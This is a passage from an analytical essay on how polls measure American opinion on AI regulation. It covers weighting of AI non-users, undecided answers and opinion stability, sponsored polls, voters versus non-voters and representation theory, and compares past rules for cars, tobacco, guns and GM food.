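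Pollsters also have to give people without the internet a way to answer. In AP-NORC's July poll, 53 of 1,165 people answered by telephone and the rest online. In Pew's February survey, 189 of 5,119 answered by telephone. Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023) explain in *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels* that leaving out offline households would distort the results, because these households trust politicians less and are more sceptical of science. Lending them tablets doesn't solve the problem, because 58% of offline households said they had no internet at home mainly because they didn't need it or weren't interested.

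Paper questionnaires may reach more people than telephone surveys. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey that first invited everyone to answer online, then mailed a paper questionnaire to those who hadn't. 2,694 people answered on paper and 2,473 online.

Still, only about 7% of American adults were offline in 2021. Every recent estimate of the share who don't use AI is far higher, so most non-users can answer an online survey if they want to.

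### What survey weighting can repair

Survey weighting means adjusting a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. When SSRS ran the first survey of Annenberg's panel in 2024, people whose education ended with high school made up 15.5% of respondents but 28.9% of adult citizens. A simple correction would count each of their answers 28.9 / 15.5 ≈ 1.9 times. College graduates made up 51.8% of respondents but 35.9% of citizens, so each of their answers would count about 0.7 times. SSRS instead adjusted for many characteristics at once and capped the largest weights, which brought the high school group up to 27% of the weighted sample.

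Polls that give more weight to people with less education also give more weight to non-users, because people with less education use AI less. Non-users get the right weight only if people with a high school education who answer surveys use AI about as much as those who don't answer. If the ones who answer are keener on technology, non-users will still count for too little, and pollsters won't be able to tell from the weighted education figures.

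Pollsters could fix this by weighting on AI use, but the major polls don't. AP-NORC weighted its July poll by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote. CBS News (2026) used almost the same list, without region, for a May poll on AI. Pew and SSRS come closer by including how often people use the internet, though SSRS does so only when it forms the panel. To weight on AI use, pollsters need a reliable figure for how many people use it, and existing estimates differ too much to provide one. Pew takes its target for internet use from the annual survey that people can answer on paper. Adding a question about AI use to a survey of that kind, with wording that other pollsters could copy, would provide a target for AI use too.

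Weighting can't make a survey represent people it excluded. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) covers 1,999 Americans who had all used an AI assistant in the past month. The researchers deliberately weighted the sample to match AI users instead of all adults. Matching it to the adult population would have given extra weight to its older and less educated members, but they also use AI, so their answers are a poor substitute for those of similar people who refuse to use it.

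Even when a poll gives non-users the right weight, readers may not be able to find out what non-users think. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults and compares Democrats with Republicans, but not users with non-users. Its main finding is that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, a group that presumably includes many users and many non-users.

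### How much non-users change the total

A poll's total is the sum of each group's share of the population multiplied by the percentage of that group who gave the answer. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 21% of adults were non-users, 45% were light users and 34% were heavy users. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was therefore

0.21 × 71 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63 ≈ 68%

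If Annenberg had left out the non-users, the other two groups would have made up the whole sample:

(0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63) / 0.79 ≈ 67%

And if non-users had been 51% of the public, as in Pew's February survey, the total would have been

0.51 × 71 + 0.49 × 67 ≈ 69%

The same calculation gives very different results for people's forecasts.

| Answer | Without non-users | Non-users 21% of the public | Non-users 51% of the public |
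| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 35% | 39% | 45% |
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 20% | 18% | 15% |

There are fewer than two pessimists for every optimist when non-users are excluded, and three when they make up 51% of the public. A newspaper could fairly describe the first public as uneasy and the second as alarmed, but about two-thirds of each would want the government to do more.

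The reason is clearer if s is the non-users' share of the public, N is their answer and U is the answer of all users together:

total = U + s × (N − U)

On regulation, the non-users' figure is only 4 points higher than the users', so every 10 points added to the non-users' share of the sample raises the total by 0.4 points. On AI's effect, the gap is nearly 19 points, so the same change raises the total by 1.9 points. No matter how a pollster weighted these three groups' answers on regulation, the total would stay between 63% and 71%.

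These calculations hold each group's answers fixed, but the 51% comes from Pew, which defines non-users differently from Annenberg. Annenberg would count many of Pew's non-users as light users. Reclassifying them wouldn't change the total, since their opinions would stay the same. The last column shows what the public would think if 51% of people were like Annenberg's non-users. It tests how sensitive the total is to the share of non-users, and is probably an extreme test.

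How pollsters weight non-users therefore matters for measuring the public mood but makes very little difference to this question about regulation. It may matter more for other policy questions. In spring, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government. Based on that survey's shares, the figure would have been about 54% without non-users and 46% if they had been 51% of the public. Non-users were only slightly more likely than heavy users to choose the states (20% compared with 15%). The main difference was that more non-users had no answer.

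### People who are not sure

Non-users say "not sure" more often than users on most of Annenberg's questions, especially specific ones.

| Question | Survey | Non-users not sure | Heavy users not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's overall effect on the US | Summer | 15% | 5% |
| Effect on education and skills | Summer | 15% | 3% |
| Effect on government services | Spring | 31% | 11% |
| Effect on household utility costs | Spring | 40% | 21% |
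| Whether federal or state government should lead | Spring | 42% | 28% |
| Whether government has regulated too little or too much | Summer | 2% | 2% |

Annenberg keeps these people in its percentages. If it dropped them, as some pollsters do, the share of non-users expecting a negative overall effect would rise from 54% to 54 / 0.85 ≈ 64%, while the share of heavy users would rise only from 29% to 31%. Non-users would look more hostile to AI even though no opinions had changed. They would also count for less in the total, because a larger share of them would be dropped.

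The last row of the table is odd because almost all non-users gave an opinion on whether government has done enough, even though 42% didn't know which level of government should regulate AI. A likely explanation is that Annenberg offered "not sure" as an answer to some questions and not to others. Someone with no opinion about regulation would then have had to pick a side or refuse to answer.

Other polls' results also depend on the answer choices they offer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by phone in March. When asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 74% said no and 13% gave no opinion. The question about whether the people leading AI development represented the respondent's interests included the choice "don't you know enough about it to say," and 46% chose it. Among people who said they knew hardly anything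 about AI, 69% chose it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of all 50 states in which 41% thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. This doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's 74%, because the question was about future regulation. But campaigners can give very different impressions of how settled public opinion is, depending on which figure they quote.

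Whether a poll records that someone has no opinion can also depend on whether they answer online or by phone. In the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), "don't know" has its own code only in telephone interviews. People who answer online and have no opinion can choose "not sure" if the question offers it, or otherwise skip the question. Pew offered "not sure" when it asked about AI's effect on society, and half of the people who had heard nothing about AI chose it, compared with 8% of those who had heard a lot.

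### Whether the other answers are real opinions

Some people who do pick an answer may have no opinion either. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, and their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views and the rest were answering more or less at random, perhaps because they didn't want to seem ignorant.

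If this is true of AI, giving non-users full weight in a poll could mean counting guesses. A retired man who has never heard of chatbots might say "too little" on Monday and "about the right amount" on Thursday, and a legislator would learn nothing from either answer.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, which allows a partial test. Their spring and summer forecasts of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64. Converse's simplest model assumes that everyone either has a fixed view or guesses. Under that model, the correlation would mean that roughly 64% had a fixed view and 36% were guessing, provided the guesses were distributed much like the real opinions.

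That is probably too harsh. Even people's reports of their own AI use were only slightly more consistent, and hardly anyone answers that question at random. The answer choices may explain part of the inconsistency, since a person with a steady, mildly gloomy view could reasonably choose "somewhat negative" in March and "equally positive and negative" in July. The political scientist Christopher Achen made this objection to Converse in 1975, arguing that vague questions caused much of the instability.

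Opinions on local data centres were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55, but opposition also rose by 12 points between the surveys. Random changes in answers would mostly have cancelled out, so many of these people must have changed their minds in the same direction.

The repeat interviews don't show how stable non-users' views on regulation are, because Annenberg published no correlation for views on regulation and none for non-users separately. The 0.64 correlation also covers only 1,089 people, presumably because the others were unsure at least once, and non-users are the most likely to be unsure. With a third round of interviews, researchers could run Converse's own test.

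Guessing would not explain why so many non-users want more regulation, however. Suppose a fifth of them chose at random among Annenberg's three answers. That would add about 7 points to each answer, so among the remaining non-users the share who said "too little" would be

(71 − 6.7) / 0.8 ≈ 80%

Random answers pull a lopsided result towards an even split, so non-users with real opinions would be more united than the published figure suggests. The same assumption would reduce the share who said "too much" from 13% to about 8%, the same as among light users, so some of the non-users who seem to think there is too much regulation may just be guessing. But people without opinions don't always choose at random. If they tend to pick whatever sounds most cautious, guessing could inflate support for regulation.

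### How polls reach decisions

Campaigners often commission polls to show politicians that the public is on their side. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The institute released its own poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement, 64% of whom said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Because the statement made public support a condition for lifting the ban, the poll was evidence for the institute's argument as well as publicity.

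Another example is the dispute over whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. Later that year, Republican leaders considered adding one to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the idea, then released a YouGov poll it had commissioned, in which 57% were against the ban and 19% in favour. Congress left the ban out. It is impossible to tell how much the poll contributed, because governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to overriding state laws. In December, President Trump nonetheless signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

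Both organisations paid for polls that supported their positions, and probably wouldn't have publicised them so widely if the results had been different. But pollsters that weren't campaigning have found similar majorities. The Associated Press and NORC paid for AP-NORC's July poll themselves, and 64% of adults in the September poll thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University runs its own polls, and its September report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development.

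A sponsor has more influence over the choice of question than over the answers. Quinnipiac asked respondents to weigh safety standards against slower development, so the 86% support it found is more impressive than the same figure would be for a question that mentioned no downside. Support would probably have been lower if the question had added "even if China gets ahead". Whoever writes the questions also chooses which decisions to ask about. Plenty of polls cover the speed of AI development, which affects both users and non-users. A county would learn more about what non-users need from a poll that asked whether benefits claimants should be able to insist on a caseworker.

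Politicians also read polls to learn what might win votes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), published after the spring survey, the political scientist Matt Levendusky said that either party could gain from AI if it convinced the public that it had the right approach. Neither party had done so by September, when AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

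### Voters and non-voters

Politicians trying to win an election have less reason to care about people who won't vote in it, so some pollsters leave nonvoters out. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports a Fox News poll of registered voters only, which excludes about 16% of adult citizens.

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) compares voters with non-voters. Verasight, a company that sells surveys, questioned 2,840 people in its own panel and used voter files to check who had voted in the 2024 elections. Among those who had voted in the general election, 59% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Voters were also slightly less likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its harms (47% against 52%). In both groups, 78% expected AI to increase unemployment.

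Verasight concludes that polls of the general public may understate the pressure on politicians to regulate AI. The gap is small for general elections, because counting only voters raises support for significant regulation from 57% to 59%. It could be much larger in primaries, where parties choose their candidates, because 71% of primary voters wanted significant regulation. A member of Congress in a safe seat may have more to fear from primary voters than from the whole electorate.

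Verasight's published results don't separate voters by AI use, so it is unclear whether elections give non-users more or less weight than polls of all adults do. Older people vote more than younger people, which should help non-users. People with less income and education vote less, which should hurt them. If non-users were half of all adults, and 60% of them voted compared with 70% of users, they would make up

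(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 46%

of the electorate. These turnout figures are invented, but a gap of that size would change the total for a question like Annenberg's on regulation by much less than a point.

Voters can be more sceptical of AI than non-voters even though AI users are less sceptical than non-users, because voting and AI use divide the public differently. A daily chatbot user who votes in every primary, for example, belongs to both the less sceptical group and the more sceptical one.

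### Whether representatives should follow the polls

In October 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but President Trump was resisting calls to slow it down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he feared China would gain an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Whether he was failing in his duty depends on whether a representative should follow public opinion or his own judgment.

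Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of independent judgement in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of Parliament owes his constituents his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion." Political theorists call a representative who acts on this view a trustee. A delegate, by contrast, does what constituents want even when she disagrees.

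The case for delegates is stronger on AI than on many older issues. Voters in an election choose between whole programmes, so a candidate can win because of inflation even if most of her supporters reject her views on AI. Voters can also infer less than usual from a candidate's party, since neither party has a settled reputation on AI. Polls let the public correct a politician on this one issue between elections. They may also counteract the influence of AI companies, which, unlike most non-users, can afford lobbyists.

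Trustees can answer that polls rarely contain usable instructions. In Verasight's survey, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, but when asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% named the companies that develop it and 28% named the government. These answers are compatible, because a law can make companies responsible, but a legislator would still have to decide which models the law covers, who tests them and what happens when one fails. Most people have no opinion on such details, whether or not they use AI.

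Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist at Berkeley, took a position between the two in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representatives should act in their constituents' interests and may use their own judgement, but shouldn't persistently go against what constituents want unless they can explain why. On this view, Trump could oppose a slowdown if he had good reason to think that losing ground to China would leave Americans worse off, but he would owe an explanation to people who had considered that risk and still wanted to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control.

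Pitkin's view seems the most reasonable of the three for AI regulation, where the public's general direction is clear but its opinions on details are not. When two-thirds of people want more regulation, and both users and non-users agree, a legislator needs a strong argument for doing nothing. She has much more freedom to decide whether the federal government or the states should write the rules.

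Non-users can both gain and lose when representatives rely on their own judgement. Nearly all members of Congress are college graduates, and in Quinnipiac's March poll 50% of employed graduates used AI in their jobs, compared with 22% of other workers. A legislator who relies on her own experience, or her staff's, may therefore be drawing on the experience of AI users without noticing. Polls can show her that many of her constituents don't use AI.

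But a delegate can only follow opinions that people have. If a state legislature is deciding whether benefits claimants may insist on a caseworker, a non-user who answers "not sure" gives a delegate nothing to act on. A trustee can still visit a benefits office, watch someone who has never used a chatbot try to appeal against a refusal, and vote accordingly.

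## How rules for cars, tobacco, guns and GM food treated people who did not use them

Governments have often had to write rules for products that some people used and others only lived alongside. Cars in American cities, cigarettes, guns and genetically modified (GM) food are four well-documented examples. In each case, non-adopters outnumbered adopters when officials made the main decisions, but they clearly got their way only on tobacco.

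### Cars

Around 1910, most Americans thought of city streets as public spaces, open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct other people. Children played in them, pedlars sold from carts, and people crossed wherever they liked. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces how this changed over the next twenty years.

Non-drivers risked losing the use of the street, and cars killed many of them. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, and about three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. According to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16.

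At first, officials mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, which took away much of the reason to own a car. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city and not to "the automobilists", and juries usually made the driver pay. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

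Low speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, so some Cincinnati residents proposed requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. More than a tenth of the population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for it in 1923. But in the November vote, 14,012 people supported the measure and 92,427 opposed it, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*.

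Norton emphasises the car trade's well-funded campaign, and the opponents did have more money. About 2,200 donors gave them $7,365.50, while one manufacturer supplied the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66. But the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed the measure. It is unlikely that all 92,427 of those voters drove cars, so many non-drivers probably voted against a measure meant to protect them. Perhaps they believed the warnings that visitors would stop coming, or noticed that a governor couldn't slow a car coasting downhill.

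The vote still frightened the manufacturers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom". To keep cars in cities, they had to change what people thought streets were for. Motor clubs promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", meaning a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in town. In city safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and a clown in New York played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped him.

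The manufacturers' trade association also set up an accident news service. Reporters filled in its forms, and the service sent newspapers statistics with its own conclusions about who was to blame. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the service, was saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents.

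Los Angeles then adopted an ordinance that other cities copied. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student, to draft it, and it took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was none, they could stop traffic by raising a hand, but the *Los Angeles Times* observed that nobody used this right because nobody believed the cars would stop. Police blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them.

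Pedestrians had no organisation to match motordom. Nearly everyone walks, and few people think walking needs a lobby. Some pedestrians tried to popularise the term "jay driver", but it did not catch on, and Norton thinks this was partly because nobody as powerful as motordom supported it.

Another possible explanation, besides organisation, is that the public preferred cars and reshaped its cities to suit them, as the historian Scott Bottles argues in an account that Norton disputes. Millions of people who had no car in 1920 had one by 1930. People without cars could have lost influence because so many of them became car owners, even if nobody silenced those who remained.

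The comparison between cars and AI fails mainly because a fast car endangers everyone on the street, whereas someone typing into a chatbot takes up no space that a non-user needs. Road deaths were also easy to see, but when software wrongly rejects a claim, the claimant may never find out what went wrong. The comparison is closer when an institution makes non-users responsible for coping with other people's AI. A bank that told a grandmother she should have recognised a fake of her grandson's voice would be treating her much as Los Angeles treated pedestrians.

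### Tobacco

Pedestrians could cite deaths caused by cars, but in 1970 non-smokers could mostly cite only sore eyes and the smell on their clothes. Mill's harm principle gives little support to a ban on those grounds. It turned out that smoke was also damaging non-smokers' health, particularly if they worked in smoky rooms or lived with smokers.

Non-smokers organised before there was strong evidence that other people's smoke harmed them. Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution in Maryland in 1971, and local branches soon appeared elsewhere. Other non-smokers went to court. Donna Shimp, an office worker allergic to smoke, sued New Jersey Bell, a telephone company, and in 1976 won an order that kept smoking out of her work area. The company already banned smoking near its telephone equipment, and the judge thought it should show at least as much concern for its staff.

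The first rules separated smokers from non-smokers. Federal regulators made airlines provide no-smoking sections from 1973, and Minnesota required no-smoking areas in most public places in 1975. These measures were only a small burden on smokers, which is perhaps why non-smokers' discomfort and a suspected risk to their health were enough to justify them.

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*. He had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those whose husbands didn't smoke, and the rate for wives of lighter smokers was in between. This rise in risk with exposure was stronger evidence that smoke caused the cancers, although critics suggested that some of the wives secretly smoked. Later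 studies found a smaller average increase in risk from living with a smoker, about 20 to 30%.

In *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Smoking* (1986), US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separating them from smokers in the same air space reduces non-smokers' exposure but doesn't eliminate it. The second conclusion mattered at least as much for the law, because it meant that no-smoking sections didn't fully protect non-smokers.

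| Year | Place | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | Minnesota | No-smoking areas in most public places |
| 1988 | US domestic flights of up to two hours | Complete ban |
| 1990 | Nearly all US domestic flights | Complete ban |
| 1995 | California | Ban in most indoor workplaces |
| 1998 | California | Ban extended to bars |
| 2004 | Ireland | Ban in enclosed workplaces, including pubs |
| 2007 | England | Similar ban |

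Most Americans believed that smoking endangered non-smokers' health before Hirayama's study was published. In 1978 the Roper polling company told the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, that nearly six in ten Americans thought so, including more than two-thirds of non-smokers and nearly half of smokers. Roper called this belief "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far. Non-smokers were right about the harm before they could prove it, which is a reason for officials to investigate a widespread worry even when the people who hold it can't yet support it with evidence.

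Irish smokers became more supportive of a smoking ban after living with one. For *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues interviewed smokers a few months before Ireland's 2004 law and again eight or nine months after it. Support for a total ban rose from 43% to 67% for workplaces, from 45% to 77% for restaurants and from 13% to 46% for pubs. At the second interview, 83% called the law a good or very good thing.

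A year after the ban, Ireland's Office of Tobacco Control reported that 93% of all adults thought it had been a good idea, including 80% of smokers. If about a quarter of adults smoked, support among non-smokers must have been roughly

(93 − 0.25 × 80) / 0.75 ≈ 97%

A politician who gave full weight to smokers' views before the ban on smoking in pubs would have expected far more resentment than the law produced. Polls of AI users about a rule they haven't experienced could mislead in the same way, though some rules turn out worse than people expected.

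Tobacco is a poor model for AI as a whole. Cigarette smoke does much the same damage wherever people breathe it, while the effects of AI depend on whether it is used to rank job applicants, fake a voice or help a laboratory find a drug. Non-smokers also gained nothing from other people's smoking, but someone who never uses AI may recover from an illness because other people used it. Tobacco is a better model for single effects of AI that researchers can measure. If a data centre ran gas turbines beside a housing estate, for example, researchers could compare illness at different distances from the site, much as Hirayama compared the wives of light and heavy smokers.

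### Guns

Gun owners are a minority of American adults, about 30%, but they have resisted new rules much more successfully than smokers have. Guns can kill people who don't own them, and those who live with an owner may be at particular risk. Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California*, found that adults who didn't own a handgun but lived with someone who did were more than twice as likely to die by homicide as people in homes without a handgun. People in homes with handguns may differ in other ways, so the guns may not account for the whole difference.

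In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 3,930 adults about specific policies for *America's Complex Relationship With Guns* (Parker, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017).

| Policy | Owners in favour | Non-owners in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing people with mental illnesses from buying guns | 89% | 89% |
| Barring purchases by people on no-fly or watch lists | 82% | 84% |
| Background checks for private sales and at gun shows | 77% | 87% |
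| A federal database of gun sales | 54% | 80% |
| Banning assault-style weapons | 48% | 77% |
| Banning high-capacity magazines | 44% | 74% |
| Letting teachers and officials carry guns in schools | 66% | 35% |

Gun owners and non-owners largely agree about who shouldn't be able to buy a gun, but they differ by about 30 points on which guns and magazines a law-abiding person may have. Heavy AI users and non-users differed by 8 points on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI.

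Agreement between gun owners and non-owners hasn't reliably produced laws. In April 2013, four months after a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school, the Senate voted on extending background checks to gun shows and online sales. A large majority of people, including most gun owners, supported the measure, but it received only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

A common explanation is that owners are more politically active. Parker and colleagues found that 21% of owners had contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12% of non-owners. But there are more than twice as many non-owners. Owners' share of the people who had contacted an official was therefore

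(0.30 × 21) / (0.30 × 21 + 0.70 × 12) ≈ 43%

If these people held the same views as others in their group, about 65% of them would support a ban on assault-style weapons, compared with 68% of the public. A politician who heard only from them would still think the ban was popular.

So the difference in activity between owners and non-owners matters less than which owners are active. About a fifth of owners said they belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against most restrictions. Forty-six percent of these members had contacted an official, compared with 15% of other owners, who were hardly more active than non-owners. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues in *Firepower* (2021) that the NRA spent decades turning gun ownership into a social identity, partly through its magazine, and then urged members to write to politicians and newspapers. Legislators heard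 much more from this organised minority than from the many owners who favoured background checks.

The US Constitution protects an individual right to keep guns, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008, but there is no established constitutional right to use a chatbot. Gun ownership also differs by party, whereas Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at the same rate. Even so, some AI users can mobilise quickly. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

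### Whether strong feelings should carry extra weight

The gun debate is an example of what the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), called the problem of intensity, in which a majority mildly prefers one policy and a minority strongly prefers another. Suppose 70 people would each gain 1 point of satisfaction from a new rule and 30 would each lose 3. The rule would pass by 70 votes to 30 but leave the group 20 points worse off. People who want to maximise total satisfaction would therefore reject the rule.

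Supporters of giving weight to how strongly people feel could add that activity is a fairly reliable measure of this, because giving up an evening to attend a hearing takes more effort than telling a pollster that you care deeply.

However, attending a hearing also takes free time, confidence and an invitation. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the people with the most at stake in total may still fail to act. If a million people would each gain $10 from a rule, none of them has much reason to campaign for it, since each will benefit whether or not she helps. If ten companies would each lose $1 million, each can afford a lobbyist. Both groups have $10 million at stake, but a legislator will hear mostly from the companies.

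Strong feeling can also be a bad reason to give a group more say. Southern senators fought civil rights laws intensely for decades, but their passion did not justify segregation. Dahl himself doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably protect intense minorities. The US Senate, for instance, protects the residents of small states whether or not they feel strongly about the issue under debate.

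Quadratic voting is an attempt to measure intensity more fairly. Like Goodin and Tanasoca's system, it gives everyone the same budget of credits to divide among many decisions. But in the version that Eric Posner and Glen Weyl describe in *Radical Markets* (2018), v votes on one decision cost v² credits. Three votes therefore cost 9 credits and ten cost 100. If a voter expects each vote to be worth b to her, and a credit is worth c, the next vote costs her about 2cv. She stops buying when

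2cv = b, so v = b / 2c

Someone who cares three times as much casts three times as many votes but uses nine times as many credits. She has little reason to exaggerate, because credits she wastes on one decision can't be used on the next.

Quadratic voting would let a retired man who wants to ban AI companions spend all his credits on stopping a widow from using one in the evenings, because the formula measures how much he cares and not whether the ban affects his own life. It also wouldn't help an eighty-year-old who has never heard of chatbots and so doesn't know she has anything to vote on.

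The intensity of people's views is probably most useful to officials as a clue that those people have something to lose. If a few illustrators write furious letters about AI training, their anger is a reason to find out what they are losing, but not a reason to side with them. Likewise, a county shouldn't conclude from benefits claimants' silence that they have nothing to lose.

### GM food

In 2003, Britain tried to hear separately from people who felt strongly about genetically modified (GM) crops and people who didn't. Scientists alter the genes of these crops, for example so that they survive a weedkiller. No company could yet grow them commercially in Britain, and only a handful of GM foods had approval for sale. Shoppers stood to lose the ability to avoid GM food, since nobody can see or taste the difference. Organic farmers stood to lose more, because they could lose their organic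 certification if pollen from a neighbour's GM crops reached their fields.

The government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran from 3 June to 18 July. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes its three parts. Anyone could attend one of about 600 public meetings or use the debate's website, and both led to a questionnaire that anyone could fill in. The third part was a set of ten closed "narrow-but-deep" groups, with 77 people in total. According to the Open University, organisers closed these groups to anyone who already knew a lot about GM crops or was involved in the controversy.

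The public returned 36,557 questionnaires. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reproduces part of the official findings, in which 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. Just afterwards, the debate's official evaluators, Rowe and colleagues, had the polling company MORI put the same attitude questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people, and Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results.

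| View | Questionnaires | Representative survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers, for example with cheaper food | 14% | 45% |
| They could benefit the environment, for example with fewer chemicals | 14% | 44% |

Self-selected participants were about as likely as the people surveyed to worry about unknown risks, but almost none of them also saw benefits. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, conclude that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. The ambivalent people mostly had not taken part, though not always for lack of interest, as 45% of those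 surveyed said they would like officials to consult them personally about GM food.

Organised campaigning accounts for some of this. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that the National Federation of Women's Institutes urged its members to attend the debate's meetings, where observers counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. The debate's board looked for coordinated replies in a random sample of 200 questionnaires and found only three people who had copied the same text. But this check would have missed people whom campaigners had persuaded to reply in their own words.

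The board also found that people who had attended a GM meeting before the debate answered no differently from those who hadn't. So both veteran activists and newcomers who cared enough to fill in a form differed from the general public.

The narrow-but-deep groups met twice, two weeks apart, and filled in the questionnaire at both meetings. Between meetings, members read about GM crops and kept diaries. At first they were mostly uncertain and often felt unable to express an opinion. By the second meeting they were more worried about nearly every risk, but also slightly more willing to accept medical benefits and benefits for developing countries. They wanted more tests and firm regulation but, unlike many people at the open meetings, they did not oppose GM unconditionally.

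The board concluded that the more people engage with GM, "the harder their attitudes and more intense their concerns". Results from 77 people with no comparison group are weak evidence for that. The participants also chose their own reading, and Coghlan notes that much of it came second-hand from interested parties. In national polls, opposition fell from 46% in June to 36% later that summer, as more people said they neither supported nor opposed GM food. MORI interviewed people face to face in their homes both times, so a change of method is unlikely to explain the fall. The debate evidently didn't harden opinion across the country.

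Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, gave the government's response to Parliament in March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). She opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested in field trials, and approved GM maize in principle, with conditions. The trials explain these decisions better than the debate does, because the beet and rape had been worse for wildlife than conventional crops and the maize had been better. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy.

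John Whittingdale, speaking for the opposition, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored the "90 per cent. of the public" who opposed GM crops. Beckett replied that the debate was never meant to be a referendum. She was right, and his figure did not describe the public. His claim shows how results from a self-selected group can be misrepresented. Within six months of the findings' publication, a senior politician was presenting the views of the most engaged people as the views of nearly everyone.

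Shoppers and supermarkets probably had more effect than the questionnaires. The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit had warned that public attitudes and retailers' policies would limit any profit from GM crops, and the large retailers kept GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. The company behind the approved maize then withdrew, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported.

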